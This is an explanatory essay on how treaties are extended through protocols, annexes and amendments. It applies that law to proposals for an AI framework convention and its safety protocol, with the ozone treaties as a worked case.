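# Protocols and annexes for an AI treaty: how a general agreement is extended to particular risks

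## How treaties are extended: frameworks, protocols, annexes and amendments

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims, duties and institutions and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements. States have used this method mostly for environmental problems. In 1985 they agreed in general terms to protect the ozone layer, and in 1987 they added a protocol, a separate treaty linked to the first, to limit particular chemicals. Many treaties also have annexes, attachments that form part of the treaty and often contain lists, limits or technical rules.

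Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue that a framework convention may be the most workable form for an AI treaty, provided that it contains firm obligations on the questions where states agree. A framework without such obligations requires little of states. Its effect depends mostly on what they add later, and therefore on the legal rules on who may change the treaty and which states each change binds.

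### Consent to be bound

No legislature makes law for all states, so treaty law starts from consent. The main rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it (a "third state") unless that state agrees. The convention formally governs only the states that have joined it. But the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* describes its rules as a codification of custom (long practice that states already accept as law), so they can also apply to states that have not joined.

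States join a treaty in steps. Negotiators first adopt the text, either by consensus, with no formal objection, or by a vote; at an international conference the default is two-thirds of the states present and voting. Adoption fixes the wording but does not bind any state. States then sign the treaty. A signature can be enough to bind a state to a routine agreement, but large treaties usually also require ratification, the act by which a signatory agrees to be bound, usually after domestic approval. The time between signature and ratification allows governments to win that approval and pass the necessary laws. During this period, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. A state that never signed can often accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification.

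Even after states ratify a treaty, it binds none of them until it enters into force. By default, that happens only when every negotiating state has consented, so a single state could block it. Drafters therefore commonly require a set number of ratifications instead. They can also base the threshold on another measure, such as share of trade. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for drafters, reproduces the terms of a 1989 copper study group, which took full effect only once states with at least 80% of the copper trade had accepted them. Entry into force can take years. The Vienna Convention opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. Strictly, a "party" is a state that has consented to a treaty that is in force for it.

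States can also join on modified terms by making a reservation, a statement on signing or joining that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state. The law allows this unless the treaty forbids it or the reservation would conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations apply reciprocally, so if one state exempts itself from an inspection clause, a party that accepts the reservation need not admit that state's inspectors either.

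### The framework and its protocols

None of these rules mentions framework conventions, which became an established technique only after 1969. *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, by the international lawyer Nele Matz-Lück (2009), finds no legal definition or fixed model for them, but does find a common structure. The framework states the objectives of the whole regime, places broad commitments on the parties and sets up a general system of governance. Detailed rules and specific targets go into other agreements, which the parties may negotiate at the same time or later.

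According to Villalobos and Maas, who build on this account, the broad commitments typically oblige a state to take "measures" or develop policies towards the treaty's aims. Though vague, these commitments are binding from the day the framework enters into force. The governing bodies usually include a secretariat and a conference of the parties, which meets regularly to review the treaty and negotiate additions. Some frameworks are hybrids. The 1989 Basel Convention on trade in hazardous waste regulated the movement of waste in detail from the start but left the harder question of who pays for damage to a later protocol.

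The alternative is what Matz-Lück calls the piecemeal approach, in which states negotiate a single treaty on a single issue as it stands at the time, with no provision for further agreements. When the next problem appears, they have to negotiate a new treaty.

How much the two-step method gains is disputed. The United Nations Treaty Collection credits protocols under a framework with making treaty-making simpler and faster. Matz-Lück is more sceptical, because a protocol is subject to the ordinary law of treaties and so is not inherently easier to negotiate or more flexible than any other agreement. The sceptical view is clearly right on the legal point, since a protocol needs its own negotiation, ratifications and entry into force. The record is also discouraging. Gehring (2007), in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, a study of environmental agreements, calls development through protocols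 and regular amendments cumbersome, and notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took about seven years from adoption to entry into force.

The gain is probably political. A standing conference saves governments from having to organise a new negotiation each time. It also assures each party of a seat at later negotiations, which makes it harder for powerful states to choose their negotiating partners issue by issue. But Villalobos and Maas warn that a framework can leave behind an institution with no real power. And if states ratify different protocols, the regime loses some of the coherence that was the reason for choosing a framework over separate treaties.

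### Protocol, annex, amendment, decision

Diplomats use these words loosely, and an instrument's title does not determine its legal effect. An instrument called a "protocol" may be an optional addition to a treaty, a set of specific duties under a framework, or an amendment to an older treaty.

A protocol, as the term is used here, is a separate treaty. A state can join the parent convention but decline the protocol, in which case it has no obligations under the protocol.

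An annex is part of its treaty, so a state that ratifies the treaty normally accepts the annex too. But many treaties provide a simpler procedure for changing annexes than for changing the main text. An annex can contain important rules, and changing it can be a significant political decision. Under the 1946 whaling convention, the actual measures for protecting whales are in an annex that a commission can amend. Gehring also cites the 1972 London Convention on dumping waste at sea, whose parties changed its annexes first to restrict and later to prohibit burning waste at sea, and to phase out the dumping of industrial and radioactive waste.

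An amendment changes the treaty's text, and normally each party has to accept it separately. Outside the ozone regime, states have rarely used regular amendments to develop the main duties of environmental treaties. They have more often used them to fix institutional or procedural rules, for instance to let the European Community join a treaty on wildlife trade.

The conference of the parties can also adopt a decision, which leaves the treaty's text unchanged and does not need ratification. The legal force of such decisions is often uncertain. In 1994 the conference of the parties to the Basel Convention decided to prohibit exports of hazardous waste from the rich countries of the OECD to countries outside it. Some parties objected that a conference could not alter their substantive obligations by decision, and in 1995 the parties adopted the ban as an amendment instead. That amendment had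 not entered into force by August 2006.

Gehring argues that the legal status of decisions makes little practical difference. A state that joins a consensus and then ignores the result damages its reputation and may undo a bargain from which it benefits. Disputes also seldom reach an outside court that would have to rule on whether the decision was binding. This argument is persuasive for the regimes Gehring studied, where most members wanted the bargain to continue. It is less persuasive where a powerful party would rather be free of a limit, because that party has good reason to insist that the decision never bound it.

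### When one party refuses an amendment

Articles 39 to 41 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention supply the rules for changing a treaty that has no rules of its own. Anyone proposing an amendment for all the parties must notify every state that has consented to the treaty, and each of them may take part in the negotiation. A party that declines the amendment remains in the treaty on the old terms, and both versions are then in force. Article 40 expressly provides for this case, although the *Treaty Reference Guide* describes the default as consent of all the parties.

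Suppose three states, Ardia, Bersk and Corvia, have a treaty under which each must notify the others before it trains an AI system with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. An amendment lowers this threshold to 10²⁶. Ardia and Bersk ratify it and Corvia refuses. Later a fourth state, Delmar, joins without expressing any preference between the versions. Article 40 treats Delmar as a party to the amended treaty and also, in its dealings with Corvia, to the old one.

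| Relations between | Threshold for notification |
|---|---|
| Ardia and Bersk | 10²⁶ |
| Delmar and either Ardia or Bersk | 10²⁶ |
| Corvia and any of the others | 10²⁷ |

If Ardia now plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, it must tell Bersk and Delmar but does not have to tell Corvia. Corvia does not have to tell anyone about a run of the same size.

This is untidy but workable for a duty to notify, because Ardia can inform some states and not others. With a ceiling on training, Ardia's promise to Bersk would restrict all of Ardia's training, because it cannot refrain from a training run for Bersk and still carry it out for Corvia. Corvia could still train up to the old limit. The more burdensome the obligation, the more attractive Corvia's position becomes and the less reason Ardia has to ratify first.

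Ardia and Bersk could also have left Corvia out from the start. Article 41 lets some parties modify a treaty between themselves if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty does not address this, they may still do so as long as the change does not affect the other parties' rights and duties or undermine the treaty's purpose. They must normally notify the other parties.

Real treaties can reach this condition on a much larger scale. In November 2004 the ozone protocol had 188 parties, and by Gehring's count its four amendments were in force for 175, 164, 121 and 84 of them. By then it took work to determine what any two parties owed each other.

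### Opting in, opting out and majority vote

All of this applies only "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and drafters have often provided otherwise.

Opting in is the arrangement closest to the default. Each state must ratify a change to be bound by it, and silence counts as refusal. This protects consent fully, but it causes delay and the patchwork just described. Under the 2000 protocol on children in armed conflict, for example, amendments need approval by the UN General Assembly and acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and even then they bind only the parties that accepted them.

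Under tacit acceptance, or opting out, the conference adopts a change, often to an annex, and after a set period, frequently 90 days, the change binds every party that has not objected. Shipping treaties keep their technical rules current mainly in this way. A government can still avoid the change by objecting in time, so formally no state is bound against its will. But inattentive or indifferent governments acquire new obligations without doing anything, and the change can take effect without the fresh ratification that would ordinarily involve a national parliament.

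The details of an opt-out clause can change its effect. Under the 1992 Baltic Sea convention, a single objection stops an annex change for everybody, so any party can veto a change by objecting before the deadline. Under a 1979 European wildlife convention, one-third of the parties must object to stop a change. The whaling convention deals directly with Ardia's problem. When one member objects, the others get extra time to object too, so that no state is committed while its competitors are not.

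States seem to have become wary of putting core rules in easily changed annexes. Gehring found that environmental treaties of the early 1970s and before often did this, while later ones mostly kept the simplified procedure for truly technical details and moved important duties into protocols. One likely reason is that governments had seen how much an annex could do. If so, they will accept fast procedures most readily where they think little is at stake.

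The third arrangement is a majority vote that binds all members, including those who voted against. The clearest example is article 108 of the UN Charter, quoted in the United Nations handbook. An amendment comes into force for all members once two-thirds of the General Assembly's members have voted for it and two-thirds of all members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. The protocol on children in armed conflict also sets a two-thirds threshold, but its amendments do not bind states that reject them.

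The Charter procedure keeps one text for all members by binding them without requiring each one's consent, but it is not quick, because it still waits for ratifications. To be fast as well, a treaty has to drop the ratifications, as the ozone protocol does when its parties tighten existing limits by vote. Legally, a state outvoted in this way did consent, because it ratified the treaty that contained the voting rule. But that means agreeing in advance to limits that nobody has yet written, and few governments will do that without some idea of how strict the limits are likely to become.

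### Who may join a protocol, and who votes

Most protocols are closed, meaning that only parties to the framework may join them, although Villalobos and Maas note that some implementing agreements admit non-parties. This rule keeps everyone in a protocol under the same general duties and institutions. It also excludes any state that would accept the protocol's specific limit but objects to part of the framework.

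Joining a protocol is usually optional, but a parent convention can require states to accept some or all of its protocols. The 1980 convention on conventional weapons, for example, requires each state to accept at least two. World trade law once let governments choose among side agreements, but the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization replaced that choice with a single package binding on all members. According to Gehring, a compulsory package works only if the new institution offers benefits large enough to attract reluctant states and can withhold those benefits from outsiders. Trade privileges meet both conditions, but a repaired ozone layer protects members and non-members alike, so a compulsory package for ozone protection may drive reluctant states away.

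The choice between a protocol and an annex also affects how a state can withdraw. Under article 44 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws must leave the whole treaty unless the treaty or the parties allow otherwise. A party that comes to dislike one annex may therefore have to leave the whole treaty to escape it, whereas a protocol is a separate treaty and can have its own withdrawal terms.

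Usually only the parties to a protocol take decisions under it, as article 17 of the UN climate convention provides. But the text of a new protocol usually comes from the conference of the parent convention, where states that do not intend to join the protocol can also speak and vote. If that conference works by consensus, any one of these states can delay or weaken the protocol before the willing states can ratify it.

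## The proposed Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges

The main proposal to use this method for AI comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose that states agree quickly on a general AI treaty and then add protocols on particular problems, beginning with catastrophic risks. They describe the proposal as a sketch for discussion and their recommendations as preliminary.

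The convention's proponents argue first that AI systems can do harm across borders, so a government may be unable to protect its citizens from a dangerous system built abroad. They also object that a few people at a handful of companies now make choices that affect everyone, including whether to build systems that far surpass human abilities.

### Three aims and nine protocols

The convention would aim to realise and share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and make decisions about its future through a legitimate and inclusive process. It would also state principles, create a conference of the parties, and provide for reviews, compliance and dispute settlement. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving any other institutions to the protocols, so that states can agree on the convention sooner.

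They list nine possible protocols. A to C concern benefits, D to G concern risks, and H and I concern decisions.

| | Possible protocol | What it would address |
|---|---|---|
| A | Access | Unequal access to safe AI tools, skills and capacity |
| B | Global public goods | Useful products, such as vaccines and green technologies, that companies and single governments have too little reason to supply |
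| C | Benefit sharing | The worldwide distribution of income from AI |
| D | Public safety | Weaponisation of AI and loss of human control over it |
| E | Concentration | Control of AI by too few people or organisations |
| F | Manipulation | Highly persuasive AI and threats to freedom of thought |
| G | Military use | Global risks from armed forces' use of AI |
| H | Legitimate decisions | How to decide on AI developments that affect all humanity |
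| I | Global reflection | Questions about the possible arrival of sentient AI, or of AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks |

The list is illustrative. Existing agreements may already cover some of these subjects, and others may suit a separate treaty. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest specific duties only for protocol D, but the problems they describe give some idea of how much the duties would have to differ between protocols.

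Benefit sharing would mostly require governments to tax the gains from AI and redistribute them through income transfers or subsidies for important goods and services. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to commit to this early, because promises to share a fortune are easier to obtain before anyone has made it. They cite the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI companies to donate all profits above a very high level, for example 1% of the world's economic output. A benefit-sharing protocol could start with the few states where the richest AI companies are based, and it would not require anyone to inspect an AI system.

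Under a protocol on military use, states would restrain their own armed forces. One danger is a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can follow. The strongest military powers matter most here, but they are also the least willing to let outsiders examine their weapons.

On public safety, by contrast, a government would have to control private developers and let others check that it was doing so. Almost every state able to build a dangerous system would have to take part, since a catastrophe that began in one country could spread to the rest. These differences in membership and verification are a good reason to prefer separate protocols to one long treaty. But separate protocols also allow a government to join the ones that benefit it and stay out of the ones that restrict it.

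### The Protocol on AI Safety

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose negotiating protocol D first. This is the Protocol on Global Public Safety and Security Risks from AI, or the Protocol on AI Safety for short. It covers deliberate misuse, such as using AI to design a pandemic virus or attack critical infrastructure, and systems that escape human control. They give it priority because the harm could include millions or even billions of deaths and could come within a few years, and because all societies want to avoid it.

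Every government wants to avoid a catastrophe, but this shared interest supports a treaty less than it seems to, because each government would prefer the others to make the sacrifices needed to prevent one. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that states will have strong incentives to break joint commitments for advantage, so they want commitments that others can verify and enforce.

The proposal includes three obligations for states. A state would have to prevent anyone within its "sphere of effective control" from developing or using an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community authorises it. It would have to follow and enforce common standards, for example on risk management, computing providers and outside safety evaluators. It would also have to cooperate with verification, including the monitoring of AI facilities.

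How strictly these duties apply to a system depends on its assessed risk, in four tiers.

| Tier | Assessed risk to global public safety | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | No common restrictions, though shared liability rules may apply |
| Two | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence, which national bodies can issue under global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system |
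| Four | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist |

The labels are easy to misread because a "tolerable" system is more dangerous than a "manageable" one. Confining tier three to a single laboratory is meant to remove the competition that leads companies or countries to cut corners on safety.

Risk here means likelihood multiplied by severity, so a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a billion deaths counts the same as a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a million deaths. Each comes to an average of 1,000 deaths a year. How much risk to accept is a political question, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that governments look to other dangerous industries for guidance. Nuclear plants, for instance, must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Estimating the risk of a given system is a job for scientists,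 who could use tests of dangerous capabilities or rough proxies such as the computing power used in training. When scientists disagree, regulators should act on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates, which is meant to give developers a reason to improve the science of risk evaluation.

The division between politics and science would be hard to maintain, however. If estimates for one system differ by a factor of a hundred, the highest one judged "reasonable" decides its tier, so whoever makes that judgment has a great deal of power.

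Five institutions, either new or adapted from existing bodies, would run the system. A council would take the political decisions, including those on enforcement, amendments to the protocol and the boundaries between tiers. A scientific commission would assess the risk of different types of AI system and keep the assessments up to date. An agency would write the licensing standards, accredit the national bodies that license and audit companies, and monitor both states and firms. It could do the licensing itself in countries without an accredited body. The joint laboratory would have the only facility authorised to train systems above the limit for licensed development, and would also do safety research. An adjudicator would hear disputes between states, as well as cases from countries without adequate laws, and recommend remedies to the council.

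Cass-Beggs and colleagues test the design against two opposite futures. In one, AI advances more slowly than expected and researchers find good ways to control it. National governments could then regulate most systems. Common rules would mainly prevent the theft of powerful models and the open release of models that could cause widespread harm. The joint laboratory would have little restricted work, and tier four would be empty.

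In the other scenario, AI advances quickly and nobody can reliably control it. The licensing system would have to stop companies inside it from building dangerous models and keep outsiders from getting the computing power to build them. Developers would keep many of the most advanced systems in the laboratory and would refrain from training the most powerful ones. The world could also move from one scenario towards the other, for instance if cheaper computing suddenly allowed many more groups to build dangerous systems.

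The institutions have to be ready for the fast scenario, which depends on excluding outsiders. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of states start the protocol but think it should eventually apply universally. The core group could not bind states that had not accepted its limits, so it would have to make them join or cut them off from advanced chips and data centres. The technology for tracking how people use computing power around the world still needed considerable research in 2024.

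### How a system would move from tier two to tier three

Suppose a company in Ardia, one of the imaginary states from the previous section, develops Heron, an AI system that helps biologists plan experiments. Ardia is a party to the protocol, and the commission has assessed systems of this type as a manageable risk. Ardia's licensing office, which the agency has accredited, checks that outside evaluators have tested Heron and that the company can protect Heron's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The office then issues a licence.

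A year later, researchers discover that Heron, combined with new laboratory software, can guide a novice through much of the work of making a dangerous virus. The council has set the upper limit of tier two at a one-in-100,000 chance of global catastrophe per year. The commission's new estimates for Heron range from one in a million to one in 20,000. Most are below the limit, but the highest is five times the limit, so under the precautionary rule Heron belongs in tier three.

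Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not say who would decide to reclassify a particular system. The commission updates risk assessments and advises the council and the agency, while the council sets the boundaries between tiers. If the commission's assessment takes effect automatically, a panel of scientists can end a company's business. If the council has to vote, Ardia can lobby to protect the company and may be able to block the decision, depending on who sits on the council and how it votes, which the proposal does not specify.

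Once Heron is in tier three, only the joint laboratory may run it, and only if the agency recommends this and the council agrees that the global benefits justify it. But Heron is already on the company's servers, and biologists use it every day. The proposal covers existing systems as well as planned ones, but it has no procedure for withdrawing existing ones, so it is unclear whether the company must delete the weights or hand them over, how soon, and whether anyone would compensate it. If the company had published the weights while Heron was still in tier two, no procedure could recover all the copies. Tier-two licences would therefore have to restrict publication of any model that might later prove more dangerous.

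If Ardia refused to shut Heron down, the agency could recommend enforcement measures to the other parties, and the council could impose sanctions. Another state could also take Ardia to the adjudicator, but the company would have no clear right to appeal against the reclassification.

Most of these gaps concern the rules for changing the treaty's limits, such as who votes and whether an outvoted party is bound. An early discussion paper can reasonably leave these open. But governments with large AI industries are unlikely to ratify the protocol without knowing the rules, because a change of tier could shut down one of their companies' main products.

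### One regime or rival blocs

Villalobos and Maas wrote their study partly to complement this proposal with a closer analysis of treaty design. Their main argument for a framework convention is that, without one, countries might form two separate treaties whose rules could conflict. The United States and allies such as the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and South Korea might make a treaty on the safety of AI models, with duties light enough to preserve their lead. Countries that felt excluded might respond with their own treaty, perhaps led by China, that demanded more sharing of benefits and stricter control of risks.

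A framework convention could include both groups, because each could accept general commitments on safety and benefit sharing before anyone had settled the details. Leaving the details for later also helps because the effects of a new technology are hard to predict, although the technology is often hard to control by the time they are clear. States that rush to negotiate a single detailed treaty could be stuck with a poor one for decades, since multilateral treaties are difficult to amend. With a framework, they can write the detailed rules when they know more, and ambitious governments can go further at home in the meantime.

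Villalobos and Maas acknowledge several objections to a framework convention. Governments can treat its vague minimum requirements as all they have to do and put off the rest. The risks from AI may be more immediate than those of climate change, or their harms harder to repair, so the world may not have time for a general treaty followed by protocols, which often take years to negotiate and enter into force. Villalobos and Maas also cite Matz-Lück's point that states tend to choose a framework when they are already deadlocked, and that the deadlock is likely to return when they negotiate the protocols. By comparison, treaties on weapons of mass destruction usually contain specific duties from the start. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, for example, includes an obligation to accept safeguards, the system for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

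The main proposed remedy is a hybrid convention, with general commitments on disputed subjects and immediate, firm duties where states already agree. An existing or new institution should be able to verify compliance from the start. If that is politically impossible, the convention should at least set up a basic verification system that the conference of the parties can strengthen without a new protocol.

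The difficulty is finding firm duties that states agree on. Villalobos and Maas point to 2024 UN resolutions that call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and to a growing view among governments and experts that some types of AI should be off limits. They suggest prohibiting highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, that may be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), or that people could misuse easily and widely. Agreeing that AI should be "trustworthy" is far from agreeing to any of these prohibitions. A ban on long-range planning looks especially hard to obtain, because developers are competing to build agents that pursue goals with little supervision.

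The hybrid also differs from the Canadian proposal by putting the strict safety limits in the convention itself, as Villalobos and Maas prefer. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would keep the convention's obligations light, so that nearly every state could join, and leave the limits to a protocol that a core group could adopt first. A state could then join the convention and refuse the protocol. Under the hybrid, a state has to accept the limits to get anything else from the regime, but a powerful state that dislikes them may reject the whole treaty. The choice depends on whether the benefits of membership would persuade such a state to accept the limits.

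Villalobos and Maas propose that the convention list future protocols on the subjects that remain open and oblige the parties to negotiate them, perhaps by set dates. The parties could add others as new problems appeared. This would at least give the conference of the parties an agenda and make delay more visible, but it could not guarantee a result, because a state can take part in the negotiations and still refuse to agree.

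They also propose economic incentives. Parties could make access to their markets depend on compliance with AI standards, which might influence companies even in countries outside the treaty. They could also reserve certain benefits of AI for states that accept the treaty's duties, much as the non-proliferation regime does with nuclear technology. This would meet Gehring's condition that a compulsory package needs benefits that members can withhold from outsiders. But the benefits of AI are becoming harder to withhold. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as trying to win over the rest of the world with open-source AI. A country that can download a good model has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for one. Access to scarce computing power would probably be a stronger incentive.

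### What governments have done since 2024

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called at the UN General Assembly for a UN framework convention on AI safety. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to ask for a pause in AI development, but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help. It is unclear whether Singapore drew on the paper by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, and its call for a convention does not imply support for their four tiers or joint laboratory.

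The UN already has two bodies that could prepare such negotiations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to summarise the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The panel slightly resembles the proposed commission, but neither body can impose duties on states. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends that the dialogue produce a single framework instrument with annexes, which governments could negotiate and implement, instead of another declaration of principles.

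In November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, and a treaty could reserve access to such pools for its parties. But Guterres is about to leave office, which is one reason Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, consider the choice of the next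 secretary-general critical. Most of the year he set for developing the framework will fall in that person's term.

Support within the UN has become more divided. In March 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. On 25 November 2026, two days after Guterres spoke, a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft backed the UN as a forum for governments to discuss civilian uses of AI, and the United States and the European Union objected to it. The default rule for adopting a treaty at a conference requires a two-thirds majority, which would have been 91 of those 136 votes. The dispute was partly about which forum should handle AI, so some of the states that voted no might still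 support a safety treaty negotiated elsewhere.

Meanwhile, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI between the United States and China. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) notes that the two countries had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024. Roytburg reports that the governments held one shortly before the leaders met in Washington in September. After that summit the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes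 that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

These talks fit neither of the blocs Villalobos and Maas feared, and they have not led towards a global treaty. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on safety and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. A UN convention could open without the United States, but a safety protocol that did not cover American developers would leave out many of the systems it was meant to control.

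The most specific result so far is on military use, the subject of protocol G. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in a television interview on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment from that interview: that humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that a human must be involved before either side launches a "major military operation". The second, narrower version would leave each side free to automate smaller operations, so a protocol would have to specify which version the parties had accepted.

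## The ozone treaties: lists of chemicals and limits changed by vote

The ozone treaties are the best-known case of a framework convention that led to a strict protocol. They also let governments tighten binding limits by vote, without each state ratifying the change.

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could drift upwards and destroy ozone. In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It required them to take "appropriate measures", cooperate on research and exchange information. It did not limit any chemical, and it mentioned CFCs only in an annex on research topics.

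Negotiators had tried to agree on a limit for CFCs and failed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most uses of CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community wanted a ceiling on production capacity. Each side proposed roughly what it already did at home. They adopted the general convention anyway and kept negotiating.

States adopted the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Parties had to freeze their CFC use at its 1986 level and then cut it in steps to half that level by the end of the 1990s, but they only had to freeze their halon use. The Protocol entered into force in January 1989, after at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. States had moved from a convention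 with almost no firm duties to binding limits in under four years, much faster than they later did under the climate treaties.

### How the annexes sort chemicals

The Protocol's articles contain the limits, and its annexes list the chemicals to which the limits apply. Most annexes are divided into groups, each with its own timetable. These are the dates by which parties had to end, or must end, production and consumption, apart from exempted uses:

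| Annex and group | Chemicals | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Group I | Five common CFCs | 1996 | 2010 |
| A, Group II | Three halons | 1994 | 2010 |
| B, Group I | Ten other CFCs | 1996 | 2010 |
| B, Group II | Carbon tetrachloride | 1996 | 2010 |
| B, Group III | Methyl chloroform | 1996 | 2015 |
| C, Group I | HCFCs, an early replacement for CFCs | 2020 | 2030 |
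| C, Group II | HBFCs | 1996 | 1996 |
| C, Group III | Bromochloromethane | 2002 | 2002 |
| E | Methyl bromide, a pesticide | 2005 | 2015 |
| F | HFCs, a later replacement | Reduction only | Reduction only |

Unlike the other annexes, Annex D lists products that contain CFCs or halons, such as refrigerators and fire extinguishers, so that parties can restrict trade in them.

Because the chemicals were in separate groups, the parties could end the use of some early, where industry had replacements, and give more time where it did not. HCFCs, for example, damage ozone much less than CFCs do, so the parties allowed them for longer while companies switched.

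### The weighted sum

Within a group, the Protocol limits a total. Each chemical has an ozone-depleting potential, a number that expresses how much ozone a kilogram of it destroys compared with a kilogram of CFC-11. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A*, from the UN office that serves the ozone treaties, gives these weights for the first group:

| Chemical | Ozone-depleting potential |
|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1.0 |
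| CFC-12 | 1.0 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 |
| CFC-114 | 1.0 |
| CFC-115 | 0.6 |

A country's consumption of a group is its production plus imports minus exports, with each quantity multiplied by the chemical's weight. For the chemicals *i* in a group, this is:

**Consumption = Σ weightᵢ × (productionᵢ + importsᵢ − exportsᵢ)**

Suppose that Ardia, the imaginary state from the earlier examples, used two of these chemicals in 1986. Its factories used CFC-11 to make foam and CFC-113 to clean electronic circuits.

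| Tonnes in 1986 | CFC-11 | CFC-113 |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 1,000 | 500 |
| Imports | 200 | 100 |
| Exports | 300 | 100 |
| Production + imports − exports | 900 | 500 |
| Multiplied by weight | 900 × 1.0 = 900 | 500 × 0.8 = 400 |

Ardia's consumption for the group is 1,300 weighted tonnes, so a limit of 50% allows it 650. It could halve its use of both chemicals, to 450 tonnes of CFC-11 and 250 tonnes of CFC-113. If its foam makers can switch easily but its electronics firms cannot, it could keep all 500 tonnes of CFC-113, which count as 400, and cut CFC-11 to 250 tonnes. It could also give up CFC-113 completely and use 650 tonnes of CFC-11. All three choices add up to 650 weighted tonnes.

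Ardia is in effect trading the chemicals at a fixed rate of 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113 to one tonne of CFC-11. The expected damage to the ozone layer is about the same whichever it chooses, and no international body has to know which of Ardia's industries would find the change hardest. But Ardia cannot trade across groups. Halon-1301 has a weight of 10, so if halons and CFCs shared a group, a country that gave up one tonne of that halon could use ten more tonnes of CFC-11.

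The Protocol limits production separately, using the same weights. Ardia's 1986 production figure is 1,400, so a 50% limit would allow 700. The 1987 text let a country exceed its production limit by up to 15% of its 1986 level, partly to supply developing countries. A party may also transfer part of its production allowance to another if their combined production stays within their combined limits. Companies could therefore close a small plant in one country and make the same quantity more cheaply in another.

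Production does not include chemicals that a factory destroys by an approved method or uses up as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals. Since 1993, a state has been unable to subtract exports to states outside the Protocol from its consumption. If Ardia sold 100 tonnes of CFC-11 to such a state, they would still count as Ardia's consumption, so it would have to cut 100 tonnes elsewhere.

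The parties can also revise the weights. In 1995 they lowered the weight for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6 (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). This probably made little practical difference, because methyl bromide is the only chemical in its annex and the same weight applies to a country's baseline and its current use. A new weight for CFC-113 would have mattered more, because it would have changed the rate at which countries could trade it against other CFCs.

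### Tightening a limit by vote

The parties can change a weight or tighten a limit on a listed chemical through a procedure called an adjustment, set out in article 2(9). The Ozone Secretariat must send them the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they cannot, they may vote as a last resort, and the proposal then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

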